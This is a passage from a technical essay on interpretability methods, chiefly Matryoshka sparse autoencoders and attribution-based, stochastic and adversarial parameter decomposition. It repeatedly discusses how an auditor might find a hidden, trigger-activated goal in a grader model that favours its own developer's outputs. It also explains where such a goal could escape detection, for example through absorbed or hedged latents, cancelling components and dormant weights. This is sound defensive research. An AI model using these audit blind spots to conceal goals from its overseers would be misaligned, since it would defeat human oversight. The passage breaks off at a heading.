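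‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₙ‖²

plus a small auxiliary term that training on Gemma-2-2B uses to keep latents from falling out of use. The last size is the full dictionary. Early latents appear in every term, so they do best by covering general features, while later ones can specialise.

Take the token "short" again, and suppose the inner dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one.

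| Latent for "starts with S" | Sum of strengths, full dictionary | Error, full dictionary | Error, inner dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent through absorption | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

A standard autoencoder's loss includes only the first two columns, so absorption gives the lower loss. The nested loss also includes the inner dictionary's error, which doubles when the general latent is inactive.

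Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a tree of 20 features, in which a child feature can occur only if its parent does. In a standard autoencoder, parent latents stopped activating when their children were active. The Matryoshka version kept the parents active and recovered directions close to the true ones. They also found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one for female words that still responded to "Lily".

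The main test of Matryoshka autoencoders used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. BatchTopK, the closest comparison, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, here an average of 40 per token. The absorption rate on first letters was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka, which also split letters across fewer latents. Matryoshka dictionaries were considerably better at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier and at erasing one concept without disturbing others. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew, while those of other designs often got worse.

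The Matryoshka dictionary reconstructed activations slightly worse than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. The difference had little effect on the model's predictions at higher L0, where cross-entropy was about the same with either dictionary inserted. But those two percentage points of variance could easily include a small direction like B.

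The protection also works only if a size boundary falls between the general latent and the specific one, which matters for rare goals. If both lie between the same two boundaries, every term of the loss includes both or neither, so the loss discourages absorption no more than an ordinary autoencoder's does. More than half of the latents in the Gemma dictionary (34,816) lie beyond the last inner boundary. A feature active in one grading out of 10,000 would probably end up there, along with its more specific versions, because representing it would improve the inner dictionaries' reconstructions so little. Drawing the sizes at random for each batch would sometimes put a boundary between any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues did this for the artificial data, but used fixed sizes for Gemma because those scored slightly better.

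### Hedging

The inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes another error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary blends correlated features when it has too few latents to represent every feature.

A latent can mix two features because training minimizes squared error. Suppose 100 activations all contain a parent feature, 20 of them also contain its child, and the dictionary has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child 20 times, for a total squared error of 20. If it also includes about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, it makes a small error on every activation, but the total drops to 15.3. The trained latent in the paper's version of this example had almost exactly this mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the child never occurs without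 the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent active more often. Features that occur together less often than chance also mix, with the latent including a negative amount of the second one.

To detect hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, kept training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions, so without hedging the result should have been about zero. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction represented the HTML attribute used to make such links.

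By this measure, an inner dictionary of 2,048 latents is well within the range where hedging is bad, so Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging makes the parent latent respond more to the child, while absorption makes it respond less, so Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary's error its own weight to try to make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each weight three quarters of the next larger dictionary's weight improved several scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training. It did not improve the removal of spurious correlations, and they could not fully explain why. They also showed that no single weight can always balance every parent and child, so some hedging and some absorption remain.

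An auditor could mistake a hedged latent for a harmless one. If the developer's models usually write better answers than their rivals, quality and authorship are correlated, and a narrow dictionary might have a latent that mostly represents quality but partly represents authorship. The examples that activate it most strongly would be good answers, so the label "well-written answer" would look right. Any favouritism that acts through the authorship part would then look like a reward for good writing.

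### How often latents miss

Absorption studies need a concept with known correct answers, such as a word's first letter. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent is active on new text that resembles its own examples, which can be done for any latent. They collected 15 snippets that activated a latent, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and counted how many of the 10 also activated it.

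They applied this to a dictionary with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, then judged a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate their latent. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures.

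Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Sensitivity declined with width in all seven designs tested, including Matryoshka. This makes audits harder, because a wider dictionary is the obvious way to catch rarer features, but its latents are less reliable.

These averages are probably too optimistic for a hidden goal. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. Together these filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. Both would exclude a latent for a rare goal that depends on a long conversation. The method may also miss the systematic gaps that absorption creates. If the own-family latent doesn't activate on code, its examples contain no code, and a language model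 imitating them is unlikely to write any, so the latent could score close to 1 while missing every coding answer.

### Two later variants

The inner latents of a Matryoshka dictionary also vary between training runs. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a stable core of latents that matter to the model's predictions. After training, they estimated each inner latent's effect on the model's prediction loss at each token by multiplying the latent's activation by the slope of the loss along the latent's direction. They ranked the latents by the 99th percentile of this score across tokens and kept the smallest set with 90% of the total. They then trained a new dictionary with these latents' encoder directions frozen and everything else reset. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. A random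 core of the same size fell almost entirely out of use when they trained with it, so the selection method had picked out something useful. Dictionaries built on the distilled core matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several benchmarks, including absorption, though automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0.

The core would be a poor place to look for a rare goal. A latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile score of zero, so the selection drops it even if it matters a lot when active.

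*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends gating to latents whose strength can be negative. An ordinary dictionary needs two latents for opposite directions, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Here a single latent covers both and is inactive within a band around zero. The paper compares dictionaries of 16,384 such latents with ordinary gated dictionaries twice as wide, at three sites in each of two models. With L0 at 64, the share of variance explained by the two types differed by no more than about two percentage points at every site, and the share of latents that were never active was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware dictionaries.

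In a blinded check, Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides of a latent were rarely nameable opposites, both in their design and in the others they tested. Usually, one latent stored two unrelated things. An auditor would have to read and label both sides separately, since they could infer little about the negative side from a harmless positive one. Wieciech and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not address absorption or hedging.

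### Would training on outputs help?

The original papers on gated and Matryoshka autoencoders trained them on reconstruction and report no end-to-end version. Martin-Linares and Ling use the model's prediction loss, but only to select latents already trained on reconstruction. These results therefore can't show whether the repairs would also work in a dictionary trained to match the model's outputs.

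Training a dictionary to match the model's outputs instead of its activations would not by itself remove absorption. In the "short" example, the reconstruction is identical whether the general latent is active or silent, so the later layers receive the same input and the KL divergence doesn't change, but the sparsity penalty is still lower when the latent is silent. An end-to-end dictionary would also need something like the nested loss, with the KL divergence measured separately for each size. For the five sizes used on Gemma-2-2B, that would mean running the later layers on a reconstruction five times per batch instead of once.

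### What a silent latent tells an auditor

When a latent's strength is zero on an input, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. How strongly this suggests that the feature it is named after is absent from the activation depends on how often the latent misses that feature when it is present.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader registers an answer as coming from its own model family, but the latent for this does not fire. Suppose also that this latent never gives a false alarm. If it misses 49% of true cases, which is the BatchTopK dictionary's absorption rate on first letters, the chance falls only to about 5%. If it misses 5%, the Matryoshka dictionary's rate, the chance falls to about 0.6%. This improvement would be valuable if it also held for authorship, but the benchmark gives no direct evidence that it does.

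Absorption is systematic, so repeating the test on similar answers adds less evidence than it seems to. If the latent has a gap for code, it will fail to activate on 1,000 coding answers for the same reason it failed on the first. The auditor learns more by testing different kinds of answers.

A better check is to examine the activation directly. The auditor knows who wrote each test answer, so they can train a linear probe for authorship and apply it wherever the latent is inactive. If the probe still detects the developer's own models, the activation contains the authorship information and the latent's inactivity is misleading. The auditor can then test whether the grade depends on the probe's direction by removing it from the activation, as long as they also remove other directions of similar size for comparison. If the grade changes, the auditor should look for active latents that point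 partly along the probe's direction, which is how the latent for "short" was found.

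## Splitting the weights: attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition

A dictionary of activations always leaves out part of the activation, and a rarely active goal could be in that part. Decomposing the weights can avoid this problem. A trained model's weights are a fixed list of numbers that determine its response to every possible input. Suppose an auditor splits the weights into parts that add up exactly to the original list. If the model has a mechanism that favours the developer's own models after some trigger phrase, that mechanism must be among the parts, even if the phrase never occurs in the texts used to find the parts.

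*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a method for this, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor, SPD, which takes less compute and is more robust. Both papers decompose only toy networks, most of them small enough that the researchers thought they knew the right answer beforehand.

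### Networks as sums

Writing out all of a network's weights one after another gives a single long vector, θ. A parameter component is a vector of the same length, and a decomposition is a set of components with

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ

Each component is a network of the same shape as the original, usually with most of its weights at or near zero. The components must sum to the original network's weights, which is a stricter requirement than matching its outputs, since two networks with different weights can behave identically.

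Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output only when the input requires the fact. A component like this can span layers and attention heads without any special adaptation, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder covers one place in the network.

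Decomposing weights might also keep the number of parts from growing indefinitely. Wider dictionaries tend to split general latents into ever more specific ones, with no obvious stopping point. If a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder can imitate it with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs, and its sparsity keeps improving. Weight components have to add up to that one map, so adding more components doesn't help.

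Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is a weak condition on its own. Splitting a network neuron by neuron also satisfies it, but still leaves neurons that represent several things at once. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't show which one matches the mechanisms the model uses. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, doesn't solve this problem, because it never splits a matrix into more pieces than the smaller of its two dimensions. It would find only two pieces in a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions.

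### The losses of the attribution-based method

APD therefore adds two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

faithfulness: ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖²

minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

simplicity: the sum of |s|ᵖ over all singular values s of the active components

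In the minimality loss, f(x; θ) is the original output on input x, κ(x) is the sum of the components selected as active on x, and D is a distance such as the squared error or the KL divergence. The singular values in the simplicity loss measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and the matrix's rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. When p is 1 or less, the penalty pushes small singular values to zero, which keeps the rank low.

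Selecting the active components is the hard part. Trying every combination of removals would take 2ᶜ runs per input for C components, so APD estimates the effect of each component from a slope:

A_c(x) = √(average over the outputs o of (∇f_o · P_c)²)

The gradient ∇f_o lists how much output o changes per unit change in each weight, and the dot product multiplies each entry by the component's matching weight and adds up the results. For a network whose only output is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, with weights 3 and 1 and activations 2 and 0, the gradient is (2, 0). A component that holds only w₁ gets an attribution of 6, which is exactly how much the output falls without it, and a component that holds only w₂ gets 0.

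The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in the weights, but it can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off. For example, if the two-direction grader outputs "pass" with a probability of 99.3% and one component supplies all 5 units of the log-odds, removing that component would lower the probability by 49 percentage points. The attribution predicts a fall of only 3.3 points because the slope at 99.3% is so shallow. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and expect to need better attributions for other networks.

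APD then keeps the highest attributions across a batch of inputs. With 2,048 inputs and an average of k = 1.28 components per input, it keeps the top 2,621, so a complicated input can use more components than a simple one. The network runs again with only the selected components, and training adjusts them to reproduce the original outputs. For some toy networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to reproduce activations inside the network, to guard against matching the outputs through different internal computations, as end-to-end dictionaries can.

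### The description-length argument

These requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Describing what a network does with an input requires naming each active component, which takes log₂C bits, and stating its strength, which takes α bits per rank. An active component of rank R therefore takes log₂C + αR bits to describe.

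With 1,024 components and α = 8, describing a rank-one component takes 18 bits. An input that uses three of them takes 54 bits, compared with 8,192 bits for stating the strength of all 1,024. The formula also determines when to merge components. Two rank-one components that are always active together need 36 bits separately but 26 bits as one rank-two component. Even if they are sometimes active alone, merging saves bits when both are active on more than 44% of the inputs that use either. The general threshold is α/(α + log₂C). At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, while a very large α keeps components separate unless they are almost always active together.

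The number of parts depends on α, which the researcher chooses, so no single number is correct. If the grader has one mechanism for rewarding good writing and another for rewarding its own family, and both are usually active on the same answers, a low α would merge them into one component. That component would be as easy to mislabel as a hedged latent.

### What it recovered from toy networks

Braun and colleagues started with Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. APD found a component for each. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be exact), but were only 89% as long. In a version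 with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. Training on the five-feature network was brittle and succeeded only when the attributions came from the decomposed network instead of the original.

The next network performs what Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It has 100 inputs, nearly all of them zero at any time, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each, where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions, and a residual connection adds each x directly to the output. For each function, APD learned a component that used much the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at a time. The output hardly changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they didn't. Some components also did part of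 the work for a second function, so removing them sometimes increased the error even when the components for the active inputs were kept.

Spreading the 50 neurons over two layers gave similar results, with components that spanned both layers, although more of them covered two functions.

Braun and colleagues knew the mechanisms for certain in only one network, which they built by hand. Each of its four control switches turned on a different wave-shaped function with its own ten neurons. APD separated the four functions only approximately. It put some weights into the wrong component and gave some components weights that the original network lacked. Small changes to the training settings greatly changed the results, and Braun and colleagues describe the published run as cherry-picked.

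### Cost and sensitivity

Every APD component can be as large as the network. Splitting a network with a billion weights into 10,000 components would mean training ten trillion parameters. If the number of components grows in proportion to the network's size, the memory needed grows with the square of that size. Computing the attributions also takes one backward pass per output, and a language model has an output for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Braun and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders on every layer might need just as many computing resources, and that real mechanisms probably have low rank, which would allow much smaller components.

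APD is also sensitive to its settings, especially k and the loss weights. In the compressed-computation network, one input is active on average. Setting k = 1 matches that average, but some batches then have more active inputs than APD can activate components, which encourages single components to take on two functions. At k = 1.28 this almost never happens, but most batches allow more active components than they need, and APD spread some functions over several components. Nobody would know the right k for a grader with an unknown number of mechanisms.

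### Two components that cancel

For each input, the minimality loss tests only one combination of components, with the selected ones on and all others off. This can hide a pair of components that cancel. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so if neither is among the top components, the loss is the same as if they did nothing. Their attributions would be 5 each, but neither would be selected if enough other components scored higher.

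An ablation mask is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of a component is kept. With masks m₁ and m₂ on the pair, the output differs from the original by 5m₁ − 5m₂.

| Masks on the two components | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Both at 1 (kept) | 0 |
| Both at 0 (removed) | 0 |
| Each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 | 25/6, or about 4.2, on average |
| One at 1, the other at 0 | 25 |

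A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two independent masks has a variance of 1/6. Multiplying by 5² gives the average, 25/6.

In the grader, the +5 might be a bonus for its own family, and the −5 might be a correction that works on ordinary prompts but fails when a certain phrase appears. An auditor who only removed the two together would classify both as unused and stop examining them. Removing them separately shows that each affects the grade.

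Braun and colleagues describe a worse case. Suppose someone trains 99 networks on separate tasks, with no regard for how the original network works, and defines a hundredth component as θ minus all of them. The hundred components add up exactly to θ, and on each task a single component gives the right output, yet one learns nothing from them about the original's mechanisms. But if one keeps the right component whole and adds half of the hundredth, the result is a jumble of unrelated weights and the output is wrong. They therefore call a component inactive on an input only if one can remove it, wholly or partly and in any combination with other inactive components, without changing the output. APD doesn't test this condition directly, but uses the attributions as a rough substitute.

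### Random masks and causal importance

SPD tests the condition by sampling. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V and outputs U scaled by the result. One matrix in the compressed-computation network is 50 by 1,000, so each of its subcomponents takes 1,050 numbers to store, while a full copy of the matrix takes 50,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so SPD can handle five features in two dimensions. Subcomponents that are usually active together can be grouped into larger components afterwards, but SPD has no procedure for this, and Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by inspection.

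Each subcomponent has a causal importance g for each input, from 0 to 1, which states how much of it the network needs there. Measuring this exactly would be impractical, so a very small neural network predicts it for each subcomponent from a single number, the extent of the activation along V. The training code then draws a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore uniform between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from absent to intact, and one at 0.95 can lose at most 5%.

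In each training step, the original network first processes a batch of inputs. The small networks predict the importances, and the training code draws masks, rebuilds every matrix from its masked subcomponents and runs the network again. It also runs versions in which only one matrix is masked and the rest keep their original weights, because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal. The loss is

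faithfulness + β₁·(output error with every matrix masked) + β₂·(output error with one matrix masked at a time) + β₃·(sum of gᵖ)

The last term is needed because an importance of 1 for every subcomponent on every input would otherwise be a perfect solution.

For the cancelling pair, if both have an importance of g, the average squared error is 25(1 − g)²/6. With p = 1 and a weight of 1 on this error, training minimises

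25(1 − g)²/6 + 2β₃g

which is lowest at g = 1 − 6β₃/25. At β₃ = 0.1, both importances come out at 0.976, so SPD would list two needed subcomponents where the joint removal suggested none. If the pair is only an artefact of the decomposition, such as a vector and its exact negative, training can do better still by shrinking both to nothing, since their sum doesn't change. If the pair is real, both stay on the list.

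Random masks test the average case much better than the worst case. The two masks on an unprotected pair differ by more than 0.9 in only 1% of draws. For ten such pairs that act on the same output, the average squared error is about 42, but the worst combination of masks gives 2,500. Later work therefore also uses adversarial masks, which are chosen to make the error as large as possible.

It is safest to read an importance of zero as "removable while the important subcomponents stay". Suppose the grader had two separate mechanisms for favouring its own family, either of which was enough to raise the grade. As long as one stays whole, the other can be removed freely, so SPD could give them importances of 1 and 0. An auditor who then removed only the important one might see no change in the grade, because the other would still raise it. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that an output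 need not depend on a causally important subcomponent if the network can compensate for its removal.

### The two methods compared

SPD recovered the columns of the toy networks more accurately and needed less tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true columns, followed by their relative length.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
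| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix added | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix added | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD's columns were too short because its simplicity loss penalises the size of the weights. SPD penalises only the importances, so a subcomponent keeps its full weights even when its importance comes out slightly too low.

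The added identity matrix passes the hidden activation on unchanged, so it tests the claim about linear maps. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-by-two identity matrix and used two, the fewest that can sum to it. It also decomposed a network with 51 neurons in three layers, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. SPD's results for multilayer networks still depended on the random seed.

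The two methods give different results on the compressed-computation network. Both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are active together on every input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and two colleagues, who had all worked on APD, conclude that APD's result was wrong and attribute the error to a poor choice of k.

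They are probably right, but they were unsure of the correct answer before they ran SPD, so this was not a test against a known solution. SPD can also go wrong in a similar way. With β₃ set too high, it split the same matrix into roughly one part per function. In that case, the importances fell far below 1 and the output error rose. An auditor should look for both warning signs, because parts that add up to the weights can still be the wrong parts.

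### What the compressed-computation network computes

The inputs to this network enter as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlap slightly. The residual connection therefore delivers each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a critique that first circulated in 2025, showed that the neurons consequently have to produce

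ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the overlaps. A network that computed 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The compressed-computation network does better than this, which had seemed to show that it computes more functions than it has neurons.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had already learned with the corrections also returned to the simple solution's loss as soon as they removed the corrections and fine-tuned it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along M's 50 strongest directions. So the extra performance seems to come from correcting the overlaps. Bhagat and colleagues could not work out the full mechanism, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that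 their curves come from single runs without error bars. But the effect of removing M is direct evidence for this explanation, and I find it hard to account for otherwise.

The dispute leaves part of the APD and SPD results intact. Those papers compared the components with the trained network's own neurons, and the match doesn't depend on what the neurons achieve. But the dispute does undermine the components' labels. A component described as "computes function 42" probably also helps to correct the overlaps between inputs. The researchers missed this even though they had designed both the network and its task. They did suspect a problem, and chose the name "compressed computation" to avoid claiming too much. Someone interpreting the components of a language model has far less information about what the network is doing.

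Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a better test case in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalises large errors more heavily, so the network can no longer reach a low loss by ignoring half of the functions. The resulting network computes all 100 functions about equally well. Each function uses a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. When they moved the activity for one function onto the neurons of another with a code of the same length, the strongest output switched to the other function every time. A copy built from these codes and three fitted numbers had a loss 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for a network that ignores half of the functions. They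 plan to test APD and SPD on this network. Heimersheim also worked on both APD and the critique, so much of this correction came from within the group.

### First attempts on transformers

In the toy networks, a subcomponent's importance depends only on the activation it receives. In text, it also depends on other tokens. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows than the first. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) therefore gives the predictor of causal importance a small attention layer, so that it can use information from other tokens.

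Christensen and Smith first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained on an induction task. A special token appears twice in a random sequence, the second time at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. The first layer marks the token that followed the special token, and the second layer copies it to the end. SPD found this circuit, with only one subcomponent needed in each of five of the six matrices. The matrix that carries the copied token's identity used 11, about five of them at a time. To check the first step, they removed the position information from the token that should find its predecessor, and its attention to the special token dropped from 1.0 to 0.09.

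The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its attention patterns differed, with a KL divergence of 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The difference may be harmless, since most positions in the first layer don't affect the answer. Even so, a circuit this small can match the outputs without fully matching the computation.

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, most subcomponents are not needed, and training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that the original model doesn't have. To discourage this, they also ran versions in which only a random subset of the layers came from the decomposition, so the subcomponents had to work with original layers. Hu and colleagues' bridging losses serve the same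 purpose for transcoders.

The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. Two subcomponents in the first MLP were active only on the tokens of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original GPT-2 made his sport much less likely as the answer and had little effect on the other sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse. This is good evidence that the directions matter for these facts, but weaker evidence that the facts are stored there, because other researchers have edited facts successfully in places where the network did not store them.

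An auditor could decompose the grader over a few suspicious gradings in the same way. This would take little compute and might well expose a goal that is active in them. Weights that matter only in other situations are a harder problem. If a mechanism never affects the outputs during training, its subcomponents get an importance near zero, and only the faithfulness loss constrains them. That loss fixes their sum but not how the mechanism is divided, so the mechanism could end up in unreadable fragments across many subcomponents. Some of it could also be missing, since SPD's parts add up only approximately to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds components that contain whatever the subcomponents leave out, which makes the sum exact but doesn't make a dormant goal any easier to recognise.

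## Decomposing the weights of a whole language model

Random masking rarely produces the most damaging combination of removals. This mattered little in toy networks, but in language models, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) gave decompositions that held up under random masks and failed when an optimiser chose the masks. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such an optimiser in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in spring 2026, applies VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

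### An explicit remainder

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, ablation masks and causal importances. For each weight matrix W it adds a delta-component, which contains whatever the subcomponents leave out:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)

The subcomponents and Δ therefore add up exactly to W throughout training. This would be uninformative if Δ could perform most of W's computation, so VPD fixes Δ's importance at zero on every token. The masks may then remove any fraction of Δ, and the loss penalises any resulting change in the model's outputs. A further penalty keeps the entries of Δ small, because Δ can have any rank and so could contain a complicated mechanism.

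Decomposing the weights helps an auditor with the second premise of an absence claim, that whatever the list leaves out does nothing relevant. What the decomposition leaves out is a fixed set of matrices, one for each matrix decomposed, and the auditor can switch them on and off. A dictionary's reconstruction error, by contrast, is a different vector on every token.

VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance predictors with one large transformer. It takes the inputs to all of the model's matrices at every token and outputs an importance for every subcomponent at every token, so the importances at one token can depend on later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Nobody has interpreted this transformer. Masking tests its predictions, but only on the texts used.

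### Five losses

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original outputs under harmful masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Importance on many different tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The mean squared entry of the delta-components | 10,000,000 |

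The last weight is so large only because the entries are so small. Their mean square was 0.0000024 at the end of training.

For the stochastic term, the training code picks a number from 1 to 24 at each token and masks that many of the 24 matrices, chosen at random. One run of the model covers cases from one masked matrix to all 24, whereas SPD needed an extra run for each matrix.

The exponent p in the importance term falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, the term penalises an importance of 0.1 only 1% as much as an importance of 1, which makes the early optimisation easier. When p is 0.4, it penalises it 40% as much, so by the end there is little to gain from leaving a subcomponent slightly important.

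When the importance penalty was set too high, SPD split a matrix of the compressed-computation network into spurious parts. The researchers later found that their formula had let some masks drop below zero. A small change to the importances prevented this, and most of the splitting disappeared.

### The persistent adversary

SPD draws r at random in the mask formula m = g + (1 − g)·r, whereas VPD's adversary adjusts r by gradient ascent to increase the KL divergence.

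For the pair of components that add 5 to an output and subtract 5 from it, random masks gave an average squared error of 25(1 − g)²/6. An adversary that keeps one component and removes as much as it can of the other raises the error to 25(1 − g)². With the same importance penalty of 0.1 as before, the best value of g rises from 0.976 to 0.996. The difference is small for one pair but grows when many pairs act on the same output.

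A thorough search for bad masks on every batch would take far too long, so the training code keeps one set of r values and carries it over from batch to batch, updating it three times per training step. Each value belongs to a position in the batch, such as the 17th token of the fifth text, and applies to whatever token is in that position in the next batch. The search therefore builds on thousands of earlier steps. Because the text keeps changing, it also favours masks that do damage on many texts over masks tuned to one.

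The researchers want that restriction because an adversary with complete freedom would reject good decompositions. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms still add a little noise. Suppose 100 of them each add +0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of around 0.1. An adversary that can choose separately for every text could remove all the negative ones each time, leaving about 50 positive ones that sum to about 0.5. Counting all 100 mechanisms as important would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of the decomposition.

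A persistent adversary can also get stuck on masks that the decomposition has already been trained to withstand. The researchers therefore evaluate a decomposition by starting a new adversary on each batch and requiring it to use the same masks for all the texts. A long enough search of this kind still breaks the published decomposition.

### Why rank one is not simple enough

A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, but it can still be the sum of two unrelated mechanisms. The researchers cite a theoretical construction with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits start or end at exactly the same neurons, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. The researchers also saw signs of this in their own decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to do one job when the activation along V was strongly positive and an unrelated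 job when it was strongly negative.

If the two jobs never occur on the same token, the importance penalty is the same whether one merged subcomponent does both or two separate ones do one each, because the merged one is important exactly as often as the other two combined. The frequency term penalises the merged subcomponent more. For each subcomponent, it adds up the importances over a batch and multiplies the sum s by log₂(1 + s), so one large sum adds more to the penalty than two smaller sums with the same total.

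Suppose the merged subcomponent is fully important on 1,000 tokens in a batch, and each of its two jobs accounts for 500 of them. The importance penalty is 1,000 units whether or not the subcomponent is split. The frequency penalty is 1,000·log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, for the merged version and 2·500·log₂(501), or about 8,970, for the two parts. At the published weights, splitting lowers the combined penalty by about 8%. The logarithm comes from a description-length argument. An error in a frequently used part does damage on more tokens, so that part needs more digits of precision. The researchers say they chose the formula mainly because it worked and know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

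For the grader, this term might separate a harmless mechanism from a harmful one. One subcomponent could respond positively to clear prose and negatively to the phrasing of the developer's own models. Its strongest examples would mostly be well-written answers, so an auditor could easily stop after reading those and miss the negative response.

### Tuning

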